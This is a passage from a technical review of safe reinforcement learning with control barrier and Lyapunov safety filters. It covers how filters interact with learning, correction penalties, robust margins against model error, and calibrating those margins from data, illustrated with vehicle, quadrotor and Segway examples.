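In practice the problem is worse in the layer design, because the zero factor in the chain rule is exact however inaccurate the critic is. In the other design, a critic fitted to limited data is rarely perfectly flat, and its errors can move the policy back into the safe range.

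A policy that samples its actions at random can escape aliasing by chance. If the proposals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 31 percent of them exceed 2.5, which lets the learner observe the effect of harder braking. With a mean of $-1$, only about one in 4,300 does. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the environment and layer designs produce identical updates for algorithms that sample actions at random and use a critic that rates only states.

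They tested A2C, which belongs to this family, and TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. The four tasks, all simulated, were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. The filters used sets of safe actions built in advance from the task models, and the experimenters counted how often the filter intervened during training. With A2C, the two designs gave the same results, consistent with the proof. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, and several runs that used the layer instead failed to converge.

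### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

$$r-w\,\|u_0-u\|^2 .$$

With $w=1$, the penalty in the example is 12.25 for a proposal of $-1$ and 6.25 for a proposal of 0. The critic's value estimate now rises as proposals approach the safe range. The estimate also includes future penalties, so it can be higher for braking harder than 2.5 m/s² if that avoids later corrections.

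This doesn't work directly for the layer design, because the zero factor also multiplies the penalty's contribution to the critic. Earlier methods instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss, which moves proposals to the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that takes the proposal itself as input and predicts total future penalties. In every one of their TD3 tests, at least one of these two remedies made the layer design perform at least as well as the environment design with penalties. But the layer design took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

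In principle, a penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because for any policy there is another that proposes the filtered actions directly, producing the same behaviour with no penalty. In practice, a learner that explores at random incurs penalties whenever its average proposal is close to the boundary, so a large $w$ pushes its proposals away from the boundary even when the best action lies there. On the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, the penalty slightly reduced A2C's performance.

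Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects with a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, which had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the path, so the quadrotor could not track the path perfectly without violating them. They used a predictive filter, like those in the previous section, with an accurate nominal model and a measured bound on the model's error. They started training episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. The table gives each method's average return over five training runs, out of a possible 250.

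| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
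| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Policies trained without the filter lost reward when the experimenters added it. Policies trained with the filter and a small penalty came to depend on it and failed at the task without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, although the policies still violated constraints when flown without the filter. The best filtered training beat the best unfiltered training by only about 2 percent, which is small compared with the variation between tests. Filtering made a much larger difference to violations during training. The remaining violations, 0.22 percent, occurred because the experimenters had softened the constraints so that the filter's optimisation always had a solution.

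With filtered actions and safe starting states, the learner also needed 2.5 times fewer interaction steps to pass a return of 200 than with standard training. With all the modifications, each step took about five times as long to compute, so the saving mainly helps when data from the system are slow or expensive to collect.

For the hardware test, the experimenters trained policies in a simulator that included the drone's onboard software, then flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie. The policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375. Policies trained without the filter scored 264, or 312 with a penalty of 1 per violation. During training in the simulator, violations with the filter rose to 6.3 percent of steps, compared with 47.7 percent with neither filter nor penalty. The filter was also less cautious than its theory requires. The experimenters treated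 the largest model errors as outliers, and the filter's error bound was less than half the largest error measured.

### Learning to anticipate the filter

An early method that combined barrier functions with standard reinforcement learning dealt with the credit problem by learning the corrections. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, observed that a learner may keep updating its policy around proposals that the machine never executes. If the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the detour. Their controller therefore applies the sum

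$$u=u_{\text{policy}}(x)+u_{\text{past}}(x)+u_{\text{filter}}(x),$$

where a neural network $u_{\text{past}}$ approximates the total of all earlier corrections. The filter checks the sum of the first two terms, so a badly trained network cannot affect safety. As the network learns, the filter should have less and less to correct.

The filter uses a nominal model and a Gaussian process for its error, and requires the discrete-time barrier condition to hold for the worst error within two standard deviations. If no available action satisfies this, the program relaxes the condition by the smallest possible amount $\epsilon$:

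$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)h(x_t)-\epsilon .$$

Adding $\epsilon/\eta$ to both sides turns this into the ordinary barrier condition for $h+\epsilon/\eta$. If $\epsilon$ bounds the relaxation throughout the larger set where $h\ge-\epsilon/\eta$, the system stays in that set, so $h$ falls below zero by at most $\epsilon/\eta$.

The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright. The nominal model overestimated both mass and length by 40 percent. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe set during training, while the same learning algorithms without a filter violated the limit severely. By the last iteration, the filter no longer intervened. The safety theorem does not strictly cover this test, because it assumes that the model error depends only on the state. Errors in mass and length also change the modeled effect of the torque, here by a factor of about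 2.7.

In the second test, the learner controlled the fourth of five simulated cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least two metres from its neighbours. Its model ignored drag on its own car and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. Cheng and colleagues recorded the smallest gap in each episode and found no violations with the filter, whereas almost every trial without it included collisions. They used no hardware in either test and assumed they already had a valid barrier function.

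### Robust barrier layers and new obstacles

Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the network of past corrections with a differentiable filter layer. They worked in continuous time, where the filter remains a quadratic program even if $h$ is nonlinear, so a circular obstacle can have the barrier function $h=\|p-p_o\|^2-\delta^2$. Here $p$ and $p_o$ are the positions of the robot and the obstacle, and $\delta$ is the required distance. Cheng and colleagues' method allowed only linear barriers, and therefore only obstacles with flat sides.

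The designer supplies the nominal equations of motion, and a Gaussian process estimates an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. The filter enforces the barrier condition for every disturbance in the Gaussian process's confidence band. The learner can also use the equations and the estimated disturbance to simulate short trajectories as extra training data.

In a simulated task with a wheeled robot among circular obstacles, the layer alone sped up learning only slightly compared with a filter in the environment, and the extra simulated data helped more. The layer made a larger difference in a version of the car-following task where the filter could make the car brake or accelerate abruptly. With an ordinary filter and no correction network, the learner failed to find a useful policy in several runs. Emam and colleagues report no safety violations in these experiments, which they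 did not repeat on hardware.

They also tested changing the obstacles after training. A learner that trains with a filter learns low values for the areas around the training obstacles, which are misleading when the obstacles move. Their modular version therefore leaves the filter's next correction out of the estimate of future reward. The filter still corrects every executed action, so training is no less safe, but the critic learns the task almost as if there were no obstacles.

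In 200 new obstacle layouts, the modular policy reached the goal in 63 percent and the standard layer in 17 percent. A policy trained without obstacles or a filter, then given the filter afterwards, reached it in 81 percent. In a similar test with a simulated planar quadcopter, the corresponding figures were 69, 52 and 87 percent. Adding the filter only after training can therefore work best when the constraints will change, provided the learner has a safe, empty place to practise.

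### Learning a better backup policy

A filter can also hinder learning by keeping the system away from the states with the highest reward. With a backup barrier, the safe set contains only states from which a fixed emergency policy can reach a known safe region. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* enlarges this set by training a neural network as an additional backup policy, while a second network learns the task.

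For each state, the method simulates every backup policy and computes the worst safety value along its trajectory. The barrier function is a smooth approximation of the best of these values. Including an untrained network among the backup policies therefore does no harm, since the designed ones remain available. Close to a known safe region, the controller designed for that region replaces the network. The network's training reward is the safety value of its own trajectory, so improving the reward also enlarges the safe set. A more efficient way of computing gradients reduces the number of equations per simulated trajectory from 156 to 24 for a system with 12 state variables.

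The test used a simulated pendulum with limited torque. Two hand-designed backup controllers held it upright or horizontal, but the angle with the highest reward, 0.8 radians from upright, lay outside the set of states they certified as safe. As the backup network trained, the certified set grew to include this angle, and the learner earned more reward than with the two fixed backups. Neither filtered learner violated a constraint during training, while an unfiltered one repeatedly did. The filter used the exact equations of motion, and the study included no hardware test.

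### Planning with barrier constraints

Model predictive control can avoid the credit problem by including the barrier condition in each planned step, because no filter then has to replace the chosen action.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this approach without a nominal model or a given barrier function. A group of neural networks learns the dynamics and the reward, and another network learns $h$ from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. At each step, the controller samples many action sequences and predicts their results. If a sequence violates the barrier condition, the controller replaces its beginning with that of a safe one. It then executes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. If it repeatedly finds no safe sequence,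 it ignores the reward and tries to restore the safety margin.

The experiments covered three simulated vehicles, with two tasks each and 1,000 evaluation episodes per task. The new method was the only one of five to stay safe in every episode, and it had the best result among the safest methods on four of the six tasks. A simpler planner that heavily penalised predicted unsafe states also stayed safe in every episode on five tasks. The new method needed 500 training episodes, while the three methods that did not learn a model needed 5,000.

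These figures describe the finished controllers. Kaypak and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during training, when the controller sometimes found no safe plan and switched to recovery. For the vehicle that accelerates and brakes, the sensor enlarged obstacles in proportion to the square of the approach speed, which is how braking distance grows, so the designers still supplied some knowledge of the dynamics. Kaypak and colleagues also proved a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. In an example with a simulated car, the bound was close to zero over 25 steps, or half a second, but rose near obstacles for 40 and 50 steps. The method has not yet been tested on hardware.

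### Whether a filter lowers the final reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the reward below that of the best policy that never fails, even though it can only remove options. The paper defines a perfect filter in terms of the largest possible safe set, which reachability analysis computes. The filter leaves an action unchanged if the system is certain to remain in this set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that guarantees this.

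The argument treats the filter as part of the environment. Because the filter depends only on the current state and the proposed action, the filtered system is an ordinary Markov decision process. The best reward in this system equals that of the best safe policy, because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered system is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, provided it is run with the same filter. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners.

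Barrier filters are usually more restrictive than this. In the vehicle example, a perfect filter would let the vehicle hold its speed of 10 m/s for half a second and then brake fully, coming within a metre of the wall after about 1.9 seconds. The barrier filter with $\alpha=1$ makes it brake from the start, so it takes at least 2.2 seconds to get that close. If the reward depends on arriving quickly, training cannot recover the lost time. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the lost time but leaves less margin for delays and model error.

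The theorem also applies only to algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes, and neural network methods are often not guaranteed to converge. In the car-following test of Cheng and colleagues, one of the two learning algorithms, DDPG, kept a safe distance throughout training with the filter but never learned to drive efficiently.

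## How model error breaks a certificate, and margins that absorb it

A barrier filter protects a machine only if its model correctly predicts how each action changes $h$. A Lyapunov proof likewise depends on correctly predicting the fall in $V$. On the real system, model error adds a term to the barrier and Lyapunov conditions, and a large enough term with the wrong sign invalidates the proof. Engineers guard against this by tightening each condition by a margin that covers the possible error. The margin rules out states and actions that may be safe, and sometimes it rules out every action.

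### The added term

In continuous time, the true system moves according to $\dot x=f(x,u)+d(x,u)$, where $f$ is the nominal model and $d$ the model error. By the chain rule,

$$\dot V=\nabla V\cdot f+\nabla V\cdot d,\qquad \dot h=\nabla h\cdot f+\nabla h\cdot d .$$

The computer can evaluate the first part of each expression but not the second. Writing $\delta_h=\nabla h\cdot d$ for the error in the rate of change of $h$, the condition that keeps the real system safe is

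$$\nabla h\cdot f+\delta_h\ge-\alpha h .$$

A drone with 12 state variables has 12 components of model error, but only their combined effect on $h$ matters. An error at right angles to the gradient of $h$ is harmless, and one that pushes the system away from the boundary helps. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) separate the model error from the rest of the Lyapunov and barrier conditions. They note that the error term in each condition is a single number, which makes it easier to learn than the full dynamics.

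In discrete time, the Lyapunov error term is $V(f+d)-V(f)$, which is at most $L_V\|d\|$, as in the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

### Both examples under a wrong model

For the scalar system with $g=1.2$, the certified region was $|x|<5$. If the true factor is 1.3, the system converges only from $|x|<3.33$, so a third of the certified interval is unsafe. At $x=4$, for example, the policy applies its largest action, $-1$. The model predicts a next state of 3.8, but the real next state is 4.2, followed by 4.46 and 4.80, and the state keeps growing.

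Close to the goal, the same error does little harm. The policy $u=-0.7x$ now multiplies the state by 0.6 instead of 0.5, so $V=x^2$ falls to 36 percent of its value at each step instead of 25 percent. A constant disturbance, by contrast, makes the decrease condition fail in a small region around the goal, where $V$ is already too small to fall much. If $g$ really is 1.2 but something adds 0.1 to the state at every step, the state settles at 0.2 instead of zero, while the outer limit on the positive side shrinks only to 4.5.

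For the vehicle approaching the wall, the barrier function $h=p-v^2/10$ assumes a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². Suppose the wet road allows only 4. On the boundary, the filter commands full braking and the model predicts that $h$ stays at zero. In reality,

$$\dot h=-v+\frac{v}{5}\cdot4=-\frac{v}{5},$$

so $h$ falls at 2 m/s when the speed is 10 m/s. The vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop, and $h$ reserved only 10. After braking over those 10 m, $v^2=100-2\cdot4\cdot10=20$, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

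A cautious filter may never reach the boundary. In the earlier example with $\alpha=1$ and a start at 15 m, the required braking peaked at about 3.9 m/s², which the wet road can just provide. With $\alpha=5$ and a policy that holds the speed at 10 m/s, the filter first brakes at 12 m, when the vehicle can no longer stop in time. A small $\alpha$ can therefore act as a margin, but the proof does not establish how much model error it covers.

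### Where the error comes from

The table shows how five kinds of error affect the same vehicle. In each case, the vehicle is actually travelling at 10 m/s and commands full braking when its computed $h$ reaches zero.

| Kind of error | Example | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The vehicle is 10 percent heavier than in the model | 3.0 m/s |
| Missing dynamics | A downhill slope adds 0.5 m/s² | 3.2 m/s |
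| Delay | The brakes respond 0.2 seconds late | 4.5 m/s |
| State-estimation error | The speed reading is 1 m/s too low | 4.4 m/s |
| Overestimated actuation | The tyres can provide 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 4.5 m/s |

The impact speeds are similar, but the errors have to be corrected in different ways. A wrong parameter is one unknown number, so a good measurement in one state improves the model everywhere. When the model is missing dynamics, the designer may not know what form the error takes or which variables it depends on.

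*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) describes a car-racing simulation in which a barrier filter with missing dynamics performed much worse than no filter. The higher-order barrier filter was designed for a simple kinematic model, but the simulated car had tyres with limited grip and a motor with lag. With the filter, the car crashed or left the track on 29 percent of 200 layouts at 3.5 m/s and 35 percent at 4 m/s. Without it, the same planner failed on 0.5 and 6 percent.

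Delay means that an action chosen for one state takes effect in another. The same problem arises when a computer holds an action between updates. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, require the barrier condition to hold with a surplus $\zeta$ and calculate how long the action then remains safe:

$$\tau\le\frac1{L_f}\ln\Big(1+\frac{L_f\,\zeta}{(L_f+\alpha)\,L_h\,\|\dot x\|}\Big).$$

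$L_f$ and $L_h$ bound how fast the dynamics and $h$ change with the state. If $L_f$, $L_h$, $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ all equal 1 and the state changes at a rate of 10, the action is safe for about 0.05 seconds.

An estimation error makes the filter evaluate its condition at the wrong state. If the estimate is within a distance $r$ of the true state, the true $h$ can be lower than the computed value by up to $L_hr$. The error also affects the predicted rate of change of $h$. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) adapts the barrier condition to such errors.

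Overestimated actuation is the hardest error to absorb, because the machine can recover from fewer states than the model predicts. The designer then has to change $h$ itself.

### A worst-case bound

The simplest margin uses a known limit $D(x)$ on the size of the model error. In the worst case, the error pushes $h$ straight down, so the filter requires

$$\phi_0(x)+\phi_1(x)\,u-\|\nabla h(x)\|\,D(x)\ge-\alpha h(x),$$

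where $\phi_0+\phi_1u$ is the rate of change of $h$ that the model predicts. The margin does not depend on the action, so the filter remains a quadratic program. The designer has to supply $D$, for instance from tests or from the tolerances on a data sheet.

Emam and colleagues describe the error in more detail, using a flat-sided set of possible disturbances. Since $\nabla h\cdot d$ is linear in $d$, its lowest value occurs at a corner of the set, so the filter only has to check the corners. If each of the $n$ components of $d$ has its own interval, the set is a box with $2^n$ corners, or 4,096 for 12 state variables. Choosing the worse end of each interval also gives the worst case for a box, without checking every corner.

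If the actions had no limits, some action would satisfy this condition wherever $\phi_1$ is not zero. With limits, the condition cannot be met when even the best available action cannot make up for the margin. Emam and colleagues therefore let the program violate the condition at a high penalty, which gives the machine an action to execute but no guarantee for that moment.

A margin in the condition is not enough when the error concerns the actuators. Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver between 80 and 100 percent of the commanded deceleration, and the command cannot exceed 5 m/s². With the original $h=p-v^2/10$, the worst-case condition is

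$$-v+\frac v5\,(0.8u)\ge-\alpha h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\ge6.25\Big(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\Big).$$

When the vehicle is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with $\alpha=1$, the condition requires exactly 5 m/s², which the filter can command. But the vehicle may need 12.5 m to stop. An instant later the condition requires more than 5 m/s², and no action satisfies it.

Building the weaker brakes into the barrier function fixes this. With $h=p-v^2/8$, the worst-case condition becomes $u\ge5(1-\alpha h/v)$, which never requires more than 5 inside the safe set. The vehicle must then reserve more distance: 12.5 m instead of 10 m at 10 m/s, and 50 m instead of 40 m at 20 m/s. If the brakes work perfectly, the extra distance brings no benefit, and a policy rewarded for reaching the wall quickly loses some reward on every approach.

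Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, derive a margin for linear systems whose dynamics and actuator strengths are uncertain. Their filter chooses a command $r$ for a known reference model, and an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow that model. With $x_m$ as the state of the reference model, the safety condition has the form

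$$\dot h(x_m,r)\ge-\alpha h(x_m)+m_0+m_1\|r\| .$$

The term $m_0$ depends on the real state and on how far the machine is from the reference model. The term $m_1\|r\|$ covers the uncertain effect of the command, so larger commands need larger margins. The designer supplies limits on the parameter errors and on how fast $h$ and its rate can change.

The length $\|r\|$ is not linear in $r$, so the filter becomes a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. This is a convex problem whose constraints can include the length of a vector that depends linearly on the unknowns. If $m_1$ exceeds the effect of the command on $h$, increasing the command makes the worst case worse. Autenrieb and his co-authors assume that a command of zero already satisfies the condition in all such states. The designer has to check this, because if zero fails in one of these states, no other command would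 satisfy the condition.

### Accepting a slightly larger set

A designer can also leave the filter unchanged and calculate how far the system might stray outside the safe set. Suppose the action satisfies the barrier condition for the nominal model, and the error lowers the rate of $h$ by at most $\bar\delta$, so that $\dot h\ge-\alpha h-\bar\delta$. As with the relaxed condition of Cheng and colleagues, this is the ordinary barrier condition for a shifted function, here $h+\bar\delta/\alpha$. The larger set where $h\ge-\bar\delta/\alpha$ is therefore forward invariant, and a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. This property is called input-to-state safety, and the larger set shrinks to the original one as the error goes to zero. The designer needs an error bound to calculate the size of the larger set, but not to run the filter.

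A boat is approaching the edge of a swimming area, and its motor directly sets its speed through the water. The filter limits this speed to $\alpha h$, where $h$ is the distance from the edge. If an unmodelled current of 0.2 m/s pushes the boat forward, it can end up $0.2/\alpha$ metres past the edge, which is 20 cm with $\alpha=1$ and 5 cm with $\alpha=4$. A designer who knows the strongest possible current can calculate the largest overshoot and place the filter's boundary that far before the edge.

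*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows how to obtain the property when an unknown disturbance $w$ adds to the action. The controller adds $\phi_1^\top$ to an action that is safe for the nominal model. This gives

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h+\|\phi_1\|^2+\phi_1w\ge-\alpha h-\tfrac14\|w\|^2 ,$$

because $\|\phi_1\|^2-\|\phi_1\|\|w\|$ is lowest when $\|\phi_1\|=\|w\|/2$. The possible violation is then at most $\|w\|^2/(4\alpha)$, however strongly the disturbance affects $h$.

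This result does not apply to the braking vehicle. On the boundary at 10 m/s, $\phi_1=v/a=2$, so the controller would have to brake at 7 m/s², but the limit is 5. The simpler argument fails too, because it relies on the filter to raise $h$ once it is negative. At $h=-1$ and 10 m/s, with $\alpha=1$, the nominal condition requires 5.5 m/s², also above the limit. Input-to-state safety needs spare actuation at the boundary, and a barrier designed around maximum braking leaves none. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses input-to-state safety under actuator limits.

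Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, measure the error by its effect on the rate of change of $h$ instead of its full size. This usually gives a smaller enlarged set, since error components that do not affect $h$ are not counted. It also shows how much a better model improves safety. If learning reduces $\bar\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the possible violation shrinks to a fifth of its previous size.

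### Margins from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process can replace the designer's fixed bound with one that tightens as data arrive. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, assume that the model error depends only on the state. With mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each component, their condition amounts to

$$\phi_0+\phi_1u+\sum_i\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\mu_i-\beta\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\Big|\sigma_i\ge-\alpha h .$$

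The mean corrects the model, and the last sum on the left is the margin. Neither depends on the action, so the filter remains a quadratic program. Where the data are sparse, the margin can exceed what the actuators can offset, so the method certifies only states where some available action meets the condition. The system then collects data inside the certified region, which lets the region grow, as in the Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

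They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed, in an unknown wind and with limited thrust. It had to stay inside an ellipsoid 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m high. The initial barrier function limited its vertical speed at the centre to 0.40 m/s. Learning raised that limit to 1.29 m/s, and the quadrotor stayed in the certified region throughout. The test goes slightly beyond the theory, which covers only errors that depend on the state. A wrong mass changes the effect of the thrust, so the error here also depends on the action.

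Castañeda and colleagues allow for this dependence. In a control-affine system, the error in $\dot h$ consists of one part that is independent of the action and another that is proportional to it. They choose a kernel with the same structure, which makes the predicted mean linear in $u$ and the standard deviation the length of a vector that is linear in $u$. The condition is

$$\hat\phi_0+\hat\phi_1u-\beta\,\Big\|G(x)\begin{bmatrix}1\\u\end{bmatrix}\Big\|\ge-\alpha h,$$

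where the hats mark predictions corrected by the data, and the matrix $G$ describes the remaining uncertainty. This is again a second-order cone program. The confidence band needs the same kind of complexity bound as in the Lyapunov method, and the designer has to supply it. Dhiman and colleagues reach a similar program by learning the full dynamics. They require the condition to hold with a chosen probability at each update. For 95 percent, the margin is 1.64 standard deviations, but this does not cover all states at once.

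### When uncertainty leaves no safe action

A quadratic program with one barrier condition and no input limits has a solution whenever the action affects $h$, but the cone program may not. At 10 m/s on the boundary, each additional 1 m/s² of commanded braking raises $\dot h$ by 2 m/s in the vehicle's model. Suppose the data are so sparse that the true effect could be anything from $-0.5$ to 4.5 m/s. Braking harder could then make $h$ fall faster, and so could speeding up. No action passes the worst-case test, even though the brakes may work perfectly.

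Castañeda and colleagues derive exact conditions for a solution to exist. One always exists if, in at least one direction, the predicted effect of the action grows faster than $\beta$ times its standard deviation. A computer can check this from the sign of one eigenvalue before solving the program. Otherwise, large actions add more uncertainty than benefit, and a solution exists only if some moderate action is good enough. These conditions assume actions of unlimited size and apply to one moment at a time, so checking them would not reveal that the program will soon have no solution for the vehicle 12 m from the wall.

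The test used a simulated car that followed a slower one and had to keep a 1.8-second gap. The simulated car had a mass of 3,300 kg, twice the mass in the nominal model, and twice the rolling resistance. With a filter based on the nominal model, the car got too close after about seven seconds. The researchers trained the first Gaussian process on data from this failure. They then ran the new filter, stopped whenever the program had no solution, added the data and started again. After seven runs and 189 data points, the program had a solution throughout the run, and the car performed almost as well as with a perfect model.

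In every unfinished run, the program stopped having a solution before the car became unsafe, so this served as a warning. In simulation the experimenters could stop there, but a real car would need another way to stay safe. Dhiman and colleagues suggest asking a human to take over or to provide more data. The first run also had to violate the constraint to produce the initial data. On a real machine, that would be acceptable only if the limit included a buffer.

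### Learning the error in the rate of $h$

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, learn the error term without a confidence band. They write the true rate as

$$\dot h=\phi_0+\phi_1u+b(x)+a(x)^\top u$$

and fit the unknown functions $a$ and $b$ by regression. To get the data, they run the machine, record $h$ and calculate its rate of change from successive values. The filter then uses the fitted rate in its condition:

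$$\phi_0+\phi_1u+\hat b(x)+\hat a(x)^\top u\ge-\alpha h .$$

The new filter may lead the machine into states where no data has been collected. The algorithm therefore works in episodes, adding the data from each run to the earlier data and fitting the functions again. It also blends the new controller with the original one, using weights that the designer chooses by judgement and shifts towards the new controller as confidence in it grows. *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) had already applied the same approach to the Lyapunov function $V$ on a simulated Segway.

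In the barrier study, the experimenters changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 percent without updating the controller's model. To count as safe, the Segway had to stay within limits on how far and how fast it tipped. The filter based on the nominal model did not keep the simulated Segway within those limits. The learning method eventually did, both in simulation and on a real Segway.

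The condition contains no margin, so any remaining error reduces safety. Taylor and colleagues (2020) translate that error into an enlarged safe set, as described above, but someone still has to bound the error. They note that it may be larger than expected because the machine visits new states, the fitted functions are too simple, or the fitting procedure stops at a poor solution. The next section covers how to estimate such a bound from data.

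The method also assumes that a barrier function for the nominal model is valid for the real system. This is false for the vehicle with weak brakes. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, even a filter that has learned the error perfectly needs a braking command of 6.25 m/s², which is above the limit. Correcting the rate of $h$ does not help if $h$ itself marks an unrecoverable state as safe. Taylor and colleagues argue that the assumption is natural if the real system has the same actuation capability as the model, but wet roads and worn brakes change that capability.

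### Tests with less friction than the model assumed

Vamsi and colleagues tested a filter under this kind of error. They trained one neural network to predict the car's motion, a second to drive and a third to serve as the barrier function. The filter never exceeds the actuators' limits. If those limits conflict with the barrier condition, the filter violates the condition at a penalty, so the optimization problem always has a solution. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* that the errors of an identified model and a learned barrier function compound.

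All three networks learned from data with a friction coefficient of 1.0. The experimenters then lowered the friction of the simulated road and raced the car at 4 m/s on 16 new layouts, with a separate planner proposing the actions.

| Friction | Unsafe runs, planner alone | Unsafe runs, with filter | Goal reached, planner alone | Goal reached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
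| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter helped even though its model was wrong, probably partly because its design includes a margin. It limits sideways acceleration to 80 percent of what the tyres provide at a friction of 1.0, which is within the real grip at 0.85 but exceeds it at 0.70. The program also had to violate its barrier condition more often at the lower frictions, in 1.4 and 1.0 percent of steps, compared with 0.16 percent at the original friction.

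The study was limited to simulation. It had no failures in 16 runs, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

At 6 m/s, the filter failed even at the original friction. The front tyres reached the limit of their grip, and the calculated effect of steering on the barrier function passed through zero and changed sign. The filter then steered the car into the wall. An error bound in the same paper grows as $1/s^4$, where $s$ is the smallest effect the action has on the barrier condition, so halving $s$ can make the bound 16 times as large. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that a more accurate barrier function would not fix this failure and the filter would need to plan several steps ahead.

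## Estimating margins from data and testing the filtered system

A margin works only if it covers the model error, and designers rarely know how large that error can get. They can run the machine, record each prediction's error, and choose a margin that covers nearly all of the recorded errors. This works if later errors resemble the recorded ones, but they often don't while a policy is learning, because each update leads the machine to new states and actions. Some researchers therefore keep updating the margin, while others test the finished policy and its filter together.

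### Calibrating a margin for a single step

With a margin $m$, the discrete-time barrier condition becomes

$$h\big(f(x_t,u_t)\big)-m\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t).$$

Let $Y_t=h(f(x_t,u_t))-h(x_{t+1})$ be the shortfall, the amount by which $h$ turns out lower than the model predicted. If $Y_t\le m$, the real system meets the ordinary barrier condition at that step.

A method called split conformal prediction chooses $m$ from $n$ shortfalls measured on data that played no part in fitting the model. If the designer accepts a probability $p$ that the next shortfall exceeds the margin, the margin is the $k$-th smallest measurement, with

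$$k=\lceil(1-p)(n+1)\rceil .$$

For $n=99$ and $p=0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest shortfall. If the next shortfall comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin with a probability of at least 95 percent. This holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model only makes the margin larger. However, the old and new data must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The share of shortfalls that fall within a margin is called its coverage.

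### From one step to a whole episode

Coverage of 95 percent per step is weak protection over an episode, because about 12 shortfalls beyond the margin can be expected in 250 steps. To keep the total probability of any shortfall beyond the margin below 5 percent, a designer can use a union bound, which adds up the probabilities for all steps and barrier conditions. With 250 steps and eight conditions, each check may then fail with a probability of at most $0.05/2000=0.000025$.

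The formula needs at least 39,999 calibration measurements for this. With fewer, $k$ exceeds $n$, and no finite margin has the guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the union bound would have required an infinite margin on all six of their cart-pole and quadrotor tasks.

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) avoids the union bound by calibrating on whole trajectories. The designer records only the largest error in each episode and applies the same ranking argument to those maxima. Nineteen episodes are then enough for a finite margin that covers every step of a new episode with 95 percent probability. But the new episode must use the same policy and filter as the calibration episodes.

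### How the policy changes the error

For example, if the calibration data for the vehicle approaching the wall contain only gentle braking, which is possible even on the wet road, the measured shortfalls and the margin are close to zero, however much data the designer collects. That margin is too small once training moves the policy towards hard, late braking.

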